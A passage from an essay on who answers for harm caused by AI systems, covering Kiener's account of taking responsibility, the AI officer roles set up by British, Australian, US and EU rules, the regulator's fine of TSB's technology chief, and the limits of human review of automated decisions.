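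He also suggests that armies might become too cautious if they did punish people who lost the gambit. In the early 1980s, an official at the American drug regulator, the FDA, had a team ready to recommend approving a new kind of insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the drug was safe and effective but refused to sign, worried about how a quick approval would look if anything went wrong. Similarly, an officer might leave a life-saving system in storage because she would take the blame for a disaster she caused but not for one she failed to prevent.

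Chomanski acknowledges that soldiers may be bolder than drug regulators, but he points to United Nations peacekeepers. After the 1995 massacre at Srebrenica, most of them gained the authority to use lethal force to protect civilians. Twenty years later they hardly ever used it, and two legal scholars attribute this partly to fear of penalties for acting. Chomanski admits that other motives surely played a part.

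Champagne and Tonkens would welcome some of this caution, because discouraging deployment is half the purpose of their proposal. Caution does harm only if the weapon is safer than the alternative. The colonel's gun might be safer, but the army would need good evidence of that, and a commander who refuses to sign without it is doing her job.

Chomanski does not reject the gambit outright. Even if the army did nothing to Jay, he might hold himself responsible, and outsiders could blame him and ask why the army hadn't acted. The same is true of the colonel, whose signature the families could still quote if the army ignored it.

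### Making oneself answerable

Before he argued for abundance, Kiener claimed that people in suitable positions can make themselves responsible for harm caused by AI just by declaring that they are. By responsibility he meant a duty to answer for the harm, not blame or punishment. The colonel would owe the families an explanation, an apology and some effort to find out how they were coping, and she would have to take precautions against another shooting like it.

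He compared this power to promising. A promise gives its recipient control over what someone else must do, and people value that control. The families have a similar interest. The army could, out of kindness, send a press officer to explain the deaths, but he could leave whenever he liked. If the colonel has taken responsibility, she owes the families an explanation, and they can insist on it or tell her they have heard enough.

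Unlike the blank cheque, such a declaration also works after the event. Even if the colonel had signed nothing, she could still visit the families and tell them that she would answer for what the gun did. But whoever makes the declaration must have taken part in developing or using the system, because a stranger would have little to explain and might seem to be shielding people who have something to explain. If a retired general with no connection to the gun offered to answer for it, the families could reasonably feel insulted. A declaration is worth more the closer the person was to the harm and the more her part in it mattered.

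People can decline to take responsibility if doing so is voluntary, but Kiener thought they sometimes have a duty to take it, when the harm is severe and nobody else could meaningfully do so. He would also let an organisation make taking responsibility a condition of certain posts. The objections to making colonels accept punishment in advance apply much less strongly to this condition, because having to explain oneself is a lighter burden than prison or disgrace. Even an officer who accepted the post reluctantly could fairly be obliged to talk with the families.

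The main weakness of this proposal, as Kiener acknowledges, is that a person doesn't seem able to create responsibility out of nothing. His later view avoids this problem. If the colonel was already answerable because she deployed the gun and had a duty to guard against such deaths, she doesn't need to create any responsibility. Her declaration makes it fair for the families to come to her first.

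So she is answerable for the six deaths, and probably would have been even if she had signed nothing. That doesn't make her blameworthy. Her answer need not be long either. Kiener thinks that when everyone knows the lorry driver took care, he may say little more than that he did his best and that what happened was beyond his control.

The families of the farm workers would probably want more than that. The colonel can tell them why she trusted the gun and put it on that road, but not why it classified a slowing minibus as an ambush. The engineers may be able to explain that, and on Kiener's account they are answerable as well. The colonel's signature doesn't release them, and the army would be misusing it by sending the families to her and letting everyone else decline to comment.

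## Which officers have been named to answer for AI, and for what?

The British Ministry of Defence, the Australian and US governments and the European Union have made rules that give particular people a role in overseeing AI. These rules don't require anyone to promise what the colonel promised. Most of the officers answer for whether their organisation follows an AI policy, and it is often unclear who answers for what a system does.

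| Role | Who holds it | What they answer for | Power to stop a system | Whom they answer to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI Senior Officer (UK defence) | A senior leader in each defence organisation | Proper processes, training and ways to raise problems | Not stated | The ministry's second permanent secretary, through yearly statements |
| Accountable official (Australia) | One or more officials, or the chair of a committee | Carrying out the government's AI policy | Not stated | Their own agency |
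| Accountable use case owner (Australia) | One or more officials for each significant use of AI | Assessing and monitoring that use | Not stated | Their own agency, with a board or senior executive over high-risk uses |
| Chief AI Officer (Australia) | One senior executive in each agency | Getting the agency to use AI | Not stated | Their own agency |
| Chief AI Officer (US) | One official in each federal agency | Promoting AI and reducing its risks | The agency must stop failing systems; the officer can waive safeguards | The head of the agency |
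| Human overseer (EU AI Act) | Competent people whom the deployer chooses | Watching over a high-risk system in use | Yes, where appropriate | The deployer |

None of the rules sets a penalty for an officer who does the job badly. Any consequences depend on the ordinary terms of her employment and on whether anyone with power over her is dissatisfied with her work. British financial regulators, by contrast, can fine a senior manager personally.

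### Britain's senior officers for responsible AI

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) requires every major part of the ministry and the armed forces to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, or RAISO. Seventeen organisations had named one by October 2025, according to the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). They include the Army, the Royal Navy, the ministry's police force and the steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters. A minority of the organisations reported that they weren't using AI yet.

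A RAISO must make sure that her organisation gathers enough evidence before it relies on an AI system, that people know their roles, and that somebody manages the risk when ethics and military needs conflict. When developers hand a system over to its users, the RAISO on the receiving side "must understand and accept the risk of using the product". No other duty in these officer roles is as close to the colonel's signature, but it is much narrower, because she accepts a risk that somebody has assessed for her, not whatever the system may turn out to do.

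The ministry's 2025 report makes the role look even narrower. It lists tasks that RAISOs are not responsible for, including technical delivery, checking individual systems and deploying them in operations. Most risks stay with local project leaders, who pass the serious ones upwards. It is hard to see how an officer can accept the risk of using a product if she isn't responsible for checking or deploying it. Perhaps she is only vouching for the procedure that others used to judge the risk.

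So if the colonel served in the British Army, her RAISO probably wouldn't be the one to answer for the minibus. For every approved use of a system, the ministry also requires a record of who is ultimately responsible and accountable for that use. For the gun on the supply road, that record would presumably name the colonel or one of her superiors. The ministry couldn't hold the colonel solely responsible, because under its rules a system's behaviour is never the operator's responsibility alone. Someone should also have signed for the training data, for example. Recording these names is a sensible response to the problem of many hands, if people fill in the records before anything goes wrong.

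The rules are much clearer about who may approve a risky system than about who must stop one. If a use carries a critical ethical risk, the decision goes to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or in exceptional cases to ministers. If a system is causing severe harm, its deployment "must be halted in a safe manner", but the rules don't assign that job to anyone. They don't give a RAISO the power to do it, though commanders and safety officers presumably have that power under older rules.

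Each organisation's board sends the second permanent secretary a yearly statement, backed by evidence that an auditor could check. This arrangement has what Bovens calls an actor and a forum, but the forum is inside the ministry. The public gets a summary. In it, the ministry described its progress as "at a formative stage" and concluded that its organisations' governance was roughly proportionate to their use of AI. Outsiders shouldn't put much weight on that conclusion, because the ministry was judging itself.

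The rules exempt ordinary office tools such as Microsoft Copilot when the material they produce carries little risk. This seems reasonable for routine emails, which don't need an ethics review. But the false football match in Birmingham also came from Copilot, and whoever ran that search may well have thought it low-risk. The risk arose when the result went into a report that other people relied on.

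### Australia's brake and accelerator

In 2024 the Australian government told its agencies to name "accountable officials" for AI. The *Standard for accountable officials* (2024), from the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), required these officials to carry out the government's AI policy, tell the DTA about new high-risk uses, and take part in discussions across government. It specified that the policy did not make them responsible for their agency's AI use cases, meaning the particular tasks it used AI for. An agency could give them further responsibilities.

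A new version of the policy took effect on 15 December 2025. The sentence about use cases is not in the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA)'s new *Standard for accountability*, but the officials' duties are worded almost exactly as before. Removing the disclaimer therefore didn't make the officials responsible for use cases. They must still report high-risk uses, and the DTA still says that reporting isn't meant to stop an agency from going ahead.

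Instead, the new version created another role, the accountable use case owner. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Strategy and oversight* gives agencies 12 months to name an owner for each use the policy covers, so the deadline is 15 December 2026. Agencies have until 30 April 2027 to make existing uses comply. The policy covers any use that could do more than insignificant harm or that materially influences decisions about people.

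If the benefits office were Australian, its system would need an owner, who would have to assess the system's likely effects, monitor its performance, and revise the assessment when something important changed. The owner could share the role with a colleague or delegate the work. If the office rated the system as high-risk, the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* would also require a board or senior executive to govern it, and a review at least once a year of whether it was working as intended.

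These duties involve the owner and the board fairly closely in the system's results, but they don't oblige anyone to explain to the woman why her payments stopped. The DTA leaves that duty where it was before agencies used AI. Its guidance tells agencies to make sure that the agency or the official who makes a decision remains responsible for it. An official who doesn't check what an AI system produces may breach the general duty of care and diligence that Australian law places on all officials. If the law requires a minister to make a decision, a minister who relies on an unchecked output may not have made it properly.

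The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) also recommends, but does not require, recording who can start, stop or deactivate a system in normal use, and who can step in at once to prevent harm. The British rules leave this information out. The DTA advises agencies to spread such tasks among several officers where they can, so that no one person has too many. That advice conflicts with the idea of a single officer who answers for everything. It need not recreate the problem of many hands, because a forum can still judge each officer separately if each is named beside a definite task.

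Australian agencies also had to appoint Chief AI Officers by July 2026. The Department of Finance's *Chief AI Officers* (2025) compares the accountable official to a car's brake and the Chief AI Officer to its accelerator. The Chief AI Officer is "accountable for driving adoption". By that definition, an officer fails if her agency uses too little AI, but the definition doesn't cover harm the agency causes with AI.

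Nearly every agency met the deadline, many at the last moment. Information Age's *Govt agencies that missed the chief AI officer deadline* (2026) reported that 104 of the 106 agencies required to appoint an officer had done so by 1 July. One of the two exceptions was created that day. The officers are existing senior staff who need no technical expertise, and Information Age understood that they would get no extra pay. The finance minister, Katy Gallagher, told senators that agencies needed senior people who would be "driving it and responsible for it". She may have meant responsible for the agency's progress with AI, but a member of the public could easily think she also meant responsible for any harm AI causes.

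### When one person holds both jobs

The Department of Finance prefers different people to hold the two roles, though it lets agencies combine them. IP Australia, the agency that grants patents, gave both to its deputy director general. It argued that splitting them would set up a false choice between promoting AI and being accountable for its risks. This argument has some merit, because an executive who gets the credit for a new system but leaves its dangers to a colleague has little reason to be careful.

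ANAO, Australia's national audit office, examined IP Australia's use of AI in June 2026 and found it largely effective. The agency's AI tools help patent examiners but don't decide any application. However, the auditors found that responsibilities below the top level were unclear. The agency's AI policy didn't define the duties of a use case owner or identify who held the role. The auditors suggested clarifying who was responsible for the outcomes of AI systems.

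The agency was also behind on its risk assessments. Of the 30 AI tools in use, 13 had a finished assessment, five had a draft and 12 had none. The agency had paused assessing older tools until it finished an internal review, and it hadn't yet begun the regular reviews its own policy required. None of this is known to have harmed anyone. But if an unassessed tool did cause harm, parliament could call the deputy director general to explain the missing assessment, and it might struggle to find anyone whose job was to explain the tool.

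### American champions and European overseers

In the United States, President Biden's administration told agencies to appoint Chief AI Officers, and at least 57 had done so by July 2024, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. President Trump's administration kept the officers but put more emphasis on promoting AI. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), the White House budget office's current memorandum, told each agency to name an officer to "champion their agency's AI goals". A White House fact sheet, quoted by the news site MeriTalk, called the officers "change agents and AI advocates". They still have safety duties, including reducing the risks of higher-impact AI, according to the consultancy ML Strategies.

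The memorandum applies its main safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that could significantly affect people. If such a system performs badly, the agency must stop using it until the problem is fixed, and must abandon it if it can't adequately reduce the risk. That duty falls on the agency as a whole. But according to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, the officer herself can waive one or more of the safeguards, which lets the agency keep using a system that doesn't meet them.

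The law firm Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* adds that agencies must publish these waivers with a justification. This makes the waivers unusually useful to a forum holding an officer to account. If an American benefits agency waived a safeguard and the system then wrongly cut off people's benefits, a congressional committee would know which decision to ask about and who had made it.

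Other decisions would be harder to trace. Vought's memorandum requires agency policies to let agency heads delegate "accountability for risk acceptance" to officials throughout the organisation, so that the agency can act quickly. The person who accepted the risk of a benefits system might therefore be a programme manager unknown outside the agency. The memorandum also excludes AI that is part of a national security system, so it would not have covered the colonel's gun.

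Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use a high-risk AI system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in the work. High-risk uses include deciding who gets public benefits. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that the overseer can understand their limits, disregard their output and, where appropriate, interrupt them. Organisations must also suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

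This duty does not apply yet. The Act originally set it to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules.

The overseer has more direct power over a system than the other officers, but she isn't meant to represent it publicly. Article 26 doesn't require the organisation to publish her name, and she could be quite junior. Fines under the Act fall on the organisation, and each country decides how far to fine its own public bodies. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's part in certain decisions about them, but they must seek it from the organisation. In an EU version of the benefits office, the overseer might be the official who approves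 the recommendations, and the woman might never learn who the official was.

### Answering for the process and answering for the result

Everyone in the benefits office could do their job and the woman could still go two months without money. The accountable official might have put the policy in place, the owner might have assessed the system, and the board might have reviewed it and found that it makes fewer mistakes than the staff used to. If a parliamentary committee questioned these officers, each could give a full and honest account of their own work, and the committee might still not find out why the payments stopped.

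An officer who answers for the process must be able to show that her organisation made the right checks, kept the right records and trained the right people. An officer who answers for results must explain why this woman lost her money and what the office will do about it, even if the officer, like Kiener's lorry driver, was not to blame.

It is fairer to make AI officers answer for the process than for results, because an officer can make sure that an assessment happens but can't make sure that a system never errs. A forum can also examine the process before anyone gets hurt, and many bad results come from bad processes. When HMRC dropped its payroll check, for example, an officer responsible for the process could have faced questions about that decision the same day.

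Such officers also resemble Thompson's overseers, but Thompson wanted the overseers to get defects fixed. An officer who only has to show that an assessment exists can fully do her job even if nobody reads the assessment.

A bigger danger is that people will mistake an officer who answers for the process for one who answers for results. Before the office bought its system, the woman could have complained to the head of the office, who was responsible for its decisions. Once the office has an AI officer, the head may be tempted to send the woman to that officer instead. The AI officer can then correctly say that she only looks after the policy, and nobody answers for the decision the woman complained about.

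Australia's deleted disclaimer was more useful than it looked. It said that the accountable officials weren't responsible for their agency's uses of AI, which warned outsiders not to expect too much of them. Without it, the title suggests a larger job than the duties describe. The British list of things that RAISOs don't do is helpful for the same reason, and it would be more helpful if it also included whom to ask instead.

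### An officer protected from dismissal

Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, public bodies and many companies must appoint a data protection officer. She advises the organisation on the law, monitors whether it complies, and deals with the regulator. This well-established officer is not supposed to take the blame if the organisation breaks the law, because the organisation itself remains responsible for complying. She reports directly to the highest level of management, which may not tell her how to do this work, or dismiss or penalise her for doing it. Management can still dismiss her for other reasons, such as theft.

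She has this protection because her work often annoys the people who employ her. If a hospital wants to share patients' records with a software company, she may have to tell its directors that the plan is illegal. She is much more likely to do so if they can't sack her for it. But an employer needs to be able to sack an officer who answers for results, at least if Schmitz and Bryson are right about what keeps officials in line.

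Asking one person to do both jobs is therefore risky. Suppose the benefits office's AI officer must report any faults she finds and will also lose her post if the system turns out to be faulty. If she notices that it wrongly flags people who travel to look after a parent, she has a strong reason to keep quiet. RAISOs are in a mild version of this position. They report every year on whether their own organisations follow the rules, and the rules that created the role give them no special protection if the report is embarrassing. However, those rules also do not call for their removal if a system fails, so the pressure may not be great.

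The privacy law also forbids a data protection officer to have other duties that conflict with her role. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that such a conflict can arise if her other duties include deciding why and how the organisation uses personal data, because she would then be checking her own decisions. If Australia had a similar rule for AI, IP Australia could hardly have made its deputy director general responsible for both promoting and restraining the use of AI.

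An office that wants both honest warnings and someone it can remove would do better to appoint two people. The monitor could tell the head of the benefits office about the claimants who travel without fearing for her job. If the head ignored her and their payments stopped, the minister would know from the monitor's written warning whom to dismiss.

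## What happens when an officer is held liable for a system's failure?

Since 2016, British banks have had to record which executive is responsible for each part of the business, and a regulator can personally fine an executive who neglects that responsibility. In 2023, a regulator fined an executive under these rules over a failed computer system. The case involved an ordinary IT project, not AI, but it shows in detail how a regulator can trace a system's failure to one person. British regulators are relying on the same rules for AI.

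### Named people and reasonable steps

Parliament created the Senior Managers and Certification Regime after the 2008 financial crisis, when it proved very hard to hold individual bankers responsible for what large banks did. Two regulators enforce it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, tries to keep banks and insurers sound. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms treat their customers.

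The rules list the most senior jobs in a firm, such as chief executive, which are called senior management functions. One of them, "other overall responsibility", covers anyone who is the most senior person in charge of an area but holds no other function. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities setting out what she answers for, and the firm keeps a map of how everyone's responsibilities fit together. Firms must also allocate certain duties that the regulators prescribe. According to the Bank of England, one is making sure the firm follows the PRA's outsourcing rules. The "certification" part of the regime covers less senior staff, whom the firm itself must vet.

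A senior manager must take reasonable steps to ensure that her part of the business complies with the regulators' requirements. A bad result does not by itself put her in breach, because the regulator has to show that she did less than someone in her position reasonably should have done. If it succeeds, it can reprimand her publicly, fine her, restrict her work or ban her from the industry.

A senior manager who took proper care has a defence even if the result is a disaster. The colonel who signed for the autonomous gun promised far more, accepting responsibility for whatever it did. The regime therefore avoids the main objection to such a promise, which is that it can put blame on someone who took proper care.

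### TSB changes its computers

TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers, separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds's computer systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell made a takeover bid for TSB in 2015, partly to save money by moving it onto Sabadell's technology. TSB then hired Sabadell's IT subsidiary, SABIS, to build, test and run a new platform.

According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023), the statement of responsibilities for Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, covered the bank's IT and the design and management of the migration. He shared responsibility for outsourcing with another senior manager, and his part was the relationship with SABIS. TSB's register of serious risks also named him as the owner of the risk that the migration would cause "operational instability". It was therefore clear in advance that he was responsible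 for knowing whether SABIS was ready.

Abarca knew SABIS well because he had run its Spanish arm before joining TSB. The PRA did not criticise him for this, but it found that TSB had relied too heavily on SABIS as a company in the same group.

TSB had warnings before it switched systems. It had planned to switch in November 2017 but postponed the move after repeated delays. It had already put a few services on the new platform, including the mobile app and cash machines, and had problems with each. In October 2017 Abarca and other executives reported that testing had missed some of the faults behind these problems, and that recovery had been too slow. That month, a report to the board raised the concern that TSB still did not understand all the risks in SABIS's service. SABIS depended on 85 other companies, and TSB had no direct contracts with them for this work.

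On 5 April 2018, about two weeks before the planned move, SABIS sent Abarca a letter about its readiness. Some tests were unfinished, but SABIS felt "comfortable" that they would reveal no cause for concern. Only the day before, it had asked the four suppliers it considered critical to confirm they were ready. Three had replied by the time SABIS wrote to Abarca, and the fourth replied on 10 April. TSB did not receive the suppliers' statements at the time. Counting SABIS's letter, all but one of the assurances came with caveats about unfinished work.

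Abarca then had to vouch for SABIS to the board. He did so in one paragraph, dated 17 April, which repeated SABIS's expectation that it would be ready and ended, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." SABIS's letter was in an online data room but not in the board's papers, which included a 972-page memorandum recommending that the bank go ahead.

TSB switched over on the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The data moved successfully, but the platform failed almost at once. Many customers could not use online, mobile or telephone banking, and all 550 branches had trouble. The bank could not realistically go back to Lloyds's system and did not return to normal until December.

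### What he should have asked

The technical faults mostly lay in the platform's configuration, capacity and code. The PRA did not find that Abarca had caused them. It found that he had failed to take reasonable steps to establish whether SABIS was ready, and its criticisms suggest what he should have asked before the board's meeting on 18 April:

- Which tests and tasks are unfinished, and how serious would it be if they went badly?
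- What exactly did the four critical suppliers write, and did anyone at SABIS check it?
- Can SABIS and its suppliers confirm again, now that more of the work is complete, that they are ready?
- After the trouble with a few services, why should TSB believe that SABIS can run the whole bank?

Some facts favoured Abarca. TSB's contracts met the PRA's rules and made SABIS responsible for its subcontractors. Outside consultants had produced more than 40 reports on the project, and the bank's risk and audit teams each gave the board an opinion. The PRA also accepted that he had believed throughout that no migration would happen until the bank was ready. But it held that a sound contract does not replace checking what the supplier does, and that senior managers cannot outsource their responsibilities. It concluded that his conduct fell outside the range of reasonable responses for someone in his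 job.

Better questions might not have prevented the failure. SABIS finished the outstanding tests on 17 April, and a second letter could have expressed as much confidence as the first. The PRA said that Abarca's failings contributed to the disruption, but it did not have to prove that more questions from him would have prevented it. This makes the standard practical when many people contributed to a failure, because an investigator can establish what one man asked and what he told the board even if they can never establish which of the 85 companies mattered most.

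A test of reasonable steps does not remove luck from accountability, because luck largely decides whose steps a regulator examines. The PRA investigated Abarca because the migration went wrong, and it counted the 1.9 million customers affected when it judged how serious his breach was. If the platform had worked, the PRA would probably never have investigated him for taking the same steps. Luck played a similar part for the two colonels who took the same gamble.

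### How the regulator set the fine

The PRA sets a fine in five stages. It first takes away any profit from the breach, and Abarca had made none. It then takes a percentage of the person's annual income that reflects how serious the breach was. Abarca had earned £777,356.86 in the relevant tax year, and the PRA chose 15%, which came to £116,600. It cited his seniority, the length of the disruption and its earlier warning to TSB, including Abarca, that a growing bank might be especially vulnerable to such a disruption. In his favour, it made no finding that he had been dishonest or had broken the rules deliberately or recklessly.

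The next two stages allow changes for aggravating or mitigating factors and for deterrence. The PRA did not think Abarca's cooperation and clean record justified a reduction, and it saw no need for an increase. Finally, it took off 30% because he agreed to settle early, leaving a fine of £81,620.

The executive's fine was about a tenth of his annual income. The PRA and the FCA had already fined TSB a total of £48.65 million, nearly 600 times as much, and the bank had paid £32.7 million to customers who had suffered, according to the Bank of England. Fining one executive could never have raised sums like these. If the personal fine had a purpose of its own, it was to penalise the person who had neglected the job, since the bank's fine came out of the bank's money. This case doesn't show whether such penalties make other managers more careful.

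The process was slow. Abarca kept his senior management function until August 2019, more than a year after the migration, and the PRA did not fine him until almost five years after it. But the public got an explanation, which Craig Guildford's retirement from West Midlands Police did not provide. In its notice, the PRA set out what Abarca had received, when he received it and what he passed on. A customer who had lost access to her account could read the notice and learn one reason why, although she had no chance to question him.

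The settlement also left everyone else without a tribunal's ruling on whether the PRA was right about what counts as reasonable, because Abarca did not contest the case.

Penalties for senior managers have remained uncommon, and the best-known ones since then did not involve failed systems. In 2024 the FCA fined Kristo Käärmann, the chief executive of the payments company Wise, £350,000 for failing to tell it about a tax penalty. In 2025 a tribunal upheld the FCA's ban on Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays, over a letter that misled the regulator about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein. It is easier to judge whether a manager told the regulator the truth than whether he asked a supplier enough questions.

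### Who answers for a bank's AI?

The FCA does not plan extra rules for AI and relies on existing ones, including the senior managers regime. Many firms liked this approach but found it hard to tell what the existing rules required in new situations. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the FCA publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year (LawFuel, *Law & AI*, 2026).

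Some in the industry objected to the principle as well as the lack of detail, arguing that it is unduly burdensome to hold managers accountable for AI systems they don't fully understand, according to HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026). The FCA considers it reasonable to expect a degree of understanding. The objection would be strong if managers had to answer for everything a system did, but it is weaker against a duty to take reasonable steps. Abarca's mistake did not come from failing to understand the code, and a manager who cannot understand a system can still ask someone who does, limit what the system is allowed to do, or decline to use it.

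The PRA and the FCA told the Treasury Committee that a new senior management function for AI was unnecessary. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects attention in many firms to fall on the chief operations function, which normally includes technology. It also points out that several people may be involved in approving, introducing and monitoring an AI tool.

A dedicated AI manager would give the regulator an obvious person to contact. But the head of lending decides what a lending model is for, and she might pay less attention to its mistakes if a colleague were responsible for them. Leaving AI with the managers who use it avoids this problem, but they may argue over responsibility after a failure. The head of lending may say the model was a technology problem, while the head of operations may say it was a lending decision. TSB avoided this argument because it had divided the outsourcing duty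 in writing before anything went wrong. A bank could do the same for each important AI system without creating a new function.

The question will become harder as AI does more of the work. The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) expects firms and customers to delegate more financial decisions to systems that start transactions and carry out decisions within agreed limits. It also recommends that the FCA monitor the move to autonomous models and adapt its rules. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) says the senior managers regime stays as it is, though the law firm expects the FCA to clarify how the regime applies to autonomous AI.

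Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) describes a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, published in October 2026, in which 86% of 196 firms used AI. Of the 105 firms that answered the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, but mostly to support decisions that people still made and carried out.

### The October 2026 examples

On 19 October 2026 the FCA published the guidance that MPs had asked for, *AI in financial services* (2026), which sets out good practice and areas for improvement but creates no new requirements. It contains 20 short case studies and covers AI that a firm builds, buys, finds embedded in another product or gives to staff as an aid, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026).

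Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA considers it good practice for senior managers to be accountable for AI in the areas they run and to own its risks from the design stage onwards. It adds that these managers need not master the technical detail but must understand enough to oversee and challenge the use of AI. Some firms had deployed AI tools before arranging oversight, so when a risk appeared, staff had no clear route for reporting it or challenging a decision.

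National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that some firms had accepted suppliers' assurances without testing or challenging them, a failing similar to TSB's. Firms remain accountable for AI services they outsource. Another firm had built a product around a single model and had to redesign it when the model was retired.

The FCA also warned against relying too much on a human reviewer. Manual checks can falsely reassure a firm while the underlying fault remains, as Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) explains, and they can become a box-ticking exercise. So a senior manager cannot assume she has taken reasonable steps just because a member of staff approves every output.

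### A model that changes every week

TSB's migration happened once, at a known time, but an AI model that a bank rents may change many times a year. A manager's good reasons for trusting the model in January may therefore no longer hold in March.

Suppose a bank uses a rented model to write to customers who have fallen behind on their loans, and the supplier updates the model every week. Before launch, the bank tested the model on a thousand past cases, and its letters offered a payment plan whenever the bank's policy required one. In the eleventh week, an update makes the letters shorter, and they no longer mention payment plans unless the customer has asked about them. Several hundred people who qualify for a plan never hear about it.

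If the head of lending had relied on the launch test and the supplier's assurance that each update improved the model, she would be in much the same position as Abarca. SABIS's letter was 13 days old when TSB's board met, and the PRA thought he should have asked for a newer one. Her evidence would be 11 weeks old and about a different version of the model.

The October examples suggest what she should do instead. The FCA recommends that firms consider negotiating a contractual right to advance notice of model changes. It also wants them to monitor results for customers, set clear triggers for raising a problem, and keep a fallback. For this bank, reasonable steps would probably mean running the thousand test cases on each new version before customers receive its letters. Staff would also count how many customers are offered a plan each week, and someone would have the authority to return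 to the old version, or to letters written by staff, if the number fell sharply. A clerk approving the letters one at a time could easily miss the change, because each letter would look polite.

The head of lending would have to make sure that these tests happened and that a bad result reached someone who could act on it, but she would not have to run them herself. If she had done this and the update still caused harm that no sensible test would have revealed, she should not be liable. Someone would still owe the customers an explanation, and on Kiener's account that might include her.

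The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA also expects firms to include significant AI failures and near-misses in their incident reporting. If the bank caught the missing payment plans in testing, it might have to report the problem. Such reports could make the regime depend less on luck, because the regulator could examine a manager's precautions before customers were harmed.

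### What remains undefined

No regulator has said how much testing is enough for a weekly update. The October examples are illustrative, and the FCA intends to revise them as the technology changes. A manager who follows them all has good evidence of care but could still be held liable. The examples also let each firm decide what is proportionate, which is sensible for a small broker with one chatbot but gives its manager little idea of what the minimum is.

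It is also unclear what a manager should do if the supplier refuses to give notice of changes. A large bank may be able to insist, but a small one may have to choose between accepting the supplier's standard terms and doing without the model. Nobody has yet decided whether accepting those terms would be unreasonable. The supplier's own accountability is a separate question, since the senior managers regime applies to people in regulated financial firms.

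"Sufficient understanding" is also vague. The head of lending presumably ought to know that the model changes every week and can behave differently afterwards. It is much less certain that she ought to know how the supplier trains it or which kinds of customer it was never tested on. A tribunal could settle some of this, but only if a manager contests a case.

The rules for AI agents are at an even earlier stage. The FCA plans to work with firms, other regulators and AI developers on a framework for agents that act on a customer's behalf. It would cover who an agent acts for, how much authority it has and who is accountable for what it does. Until that framework exists, a manager whose bank's agent deals with another company's agent has only the general duty as guidance.

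The regime is also due for reform. In July 2025 the Treasury and both regulators consulted on making it less burdensome, for example by requiring advance approval for fewer senior appointments and moving the certification rules out of statute. The proposals were mainly administrative. They would keep the duty to take reasonable steps, and would still not specify how often the head of lending should test her model.

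### Has anyone been punished over AI?

No regulator is publicly known to have sanctioned an individual under a regime like this for an AI system's failure, in Britain or in other countries that have copied the idea, such as Australia and Ireland. One possible reason is that cases can take years. Abarca was fined almost five years after TSB's failure, and many firms' AI systems are newer than that. Where a person still makes the final decision, a regulator may also treat a failure as a lending or advice case and never mention the AI.

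This may change soon. Davidson (2026), in *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*, reported lawyers' warnings that the FCA was ready to act over failings it had detected at more than 200 financial companies. The FCA could start by telling firms to improve rather than by fining individuals. If it pursues a senior manager, the Abarca case suggests investigators will want to see what the supplier told her, what she asked in reply, and what she then told her board.

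## Does the officer control enough to be fairly blamed?

The Prudential Regulation Authority blamed Carlos Abarca for failing to do something within his power. He had nearly two weeks between SABIS's letter and TSB's board meeting to ask for better evidence. An officer who answers for an AI system may have no such opportunity. The benefits office could put her in charge of its system but give her too little time to check what it does, or no permission to switch it off.

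Blaming the officer for the system's mistakes is fair only if the office gave her the authority to change or stop the system, information about how well it works, the competence to understand that information, and the time to use it. These are practical versions of the control and knowledge that philosophers usually require for blame.

### Too many decisions to check

Suppose the office makes 40,000 decisions a week with its AI system and 1% of them, or 400, are wrong. The officer has one full-time reviewer, who spends five minutes on each case and so checks 420 in a 35-hour week. If the reviewer picks cases at random, about 1% of them, or four, will be wrong, and the other 396 or so errors will go out unchecked. He will probably catch fewer than four, since people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it properly.

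At that pace, the office would need 96 reviewers to check everything, but far fewer if they spent less time on each case. Bo's *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* quotes a press report about Lavender, an AI system that marked targets for the Israeli army. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the target was male. At 20 seconds a case, seven people could approve all 40,000 benefit decisions, and the office could truthfully say that a human looks at every one, but 20 seconds is too short to find out whether a woman has moved abroad.

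A better remedy is to check the cases most likely to be wrong. Suppose complaints show that half of all the errors fall among the 2,000 decisions a week that rely on travel data. Then 200 of those decisions, or one in ten, are wrong. If the reviewer spends his whole week on them, he will come across about 42 errors instead of four. Five reviewers could check all 2,000.

The other 200 errors would then be among 38,000 decisions that nobody checks. The office can also target only the faults it knows about, and an update could introduce new ones. So the officer should keep some random checks, although they reveal changes slowly. If the reviewer found eight errors in a week of random checks instead of the usual four, the system's error rate might have doubled, or the increase might be chance. Even if the system hadn't changed, he would find eight or more errors in about three weeks of the year.

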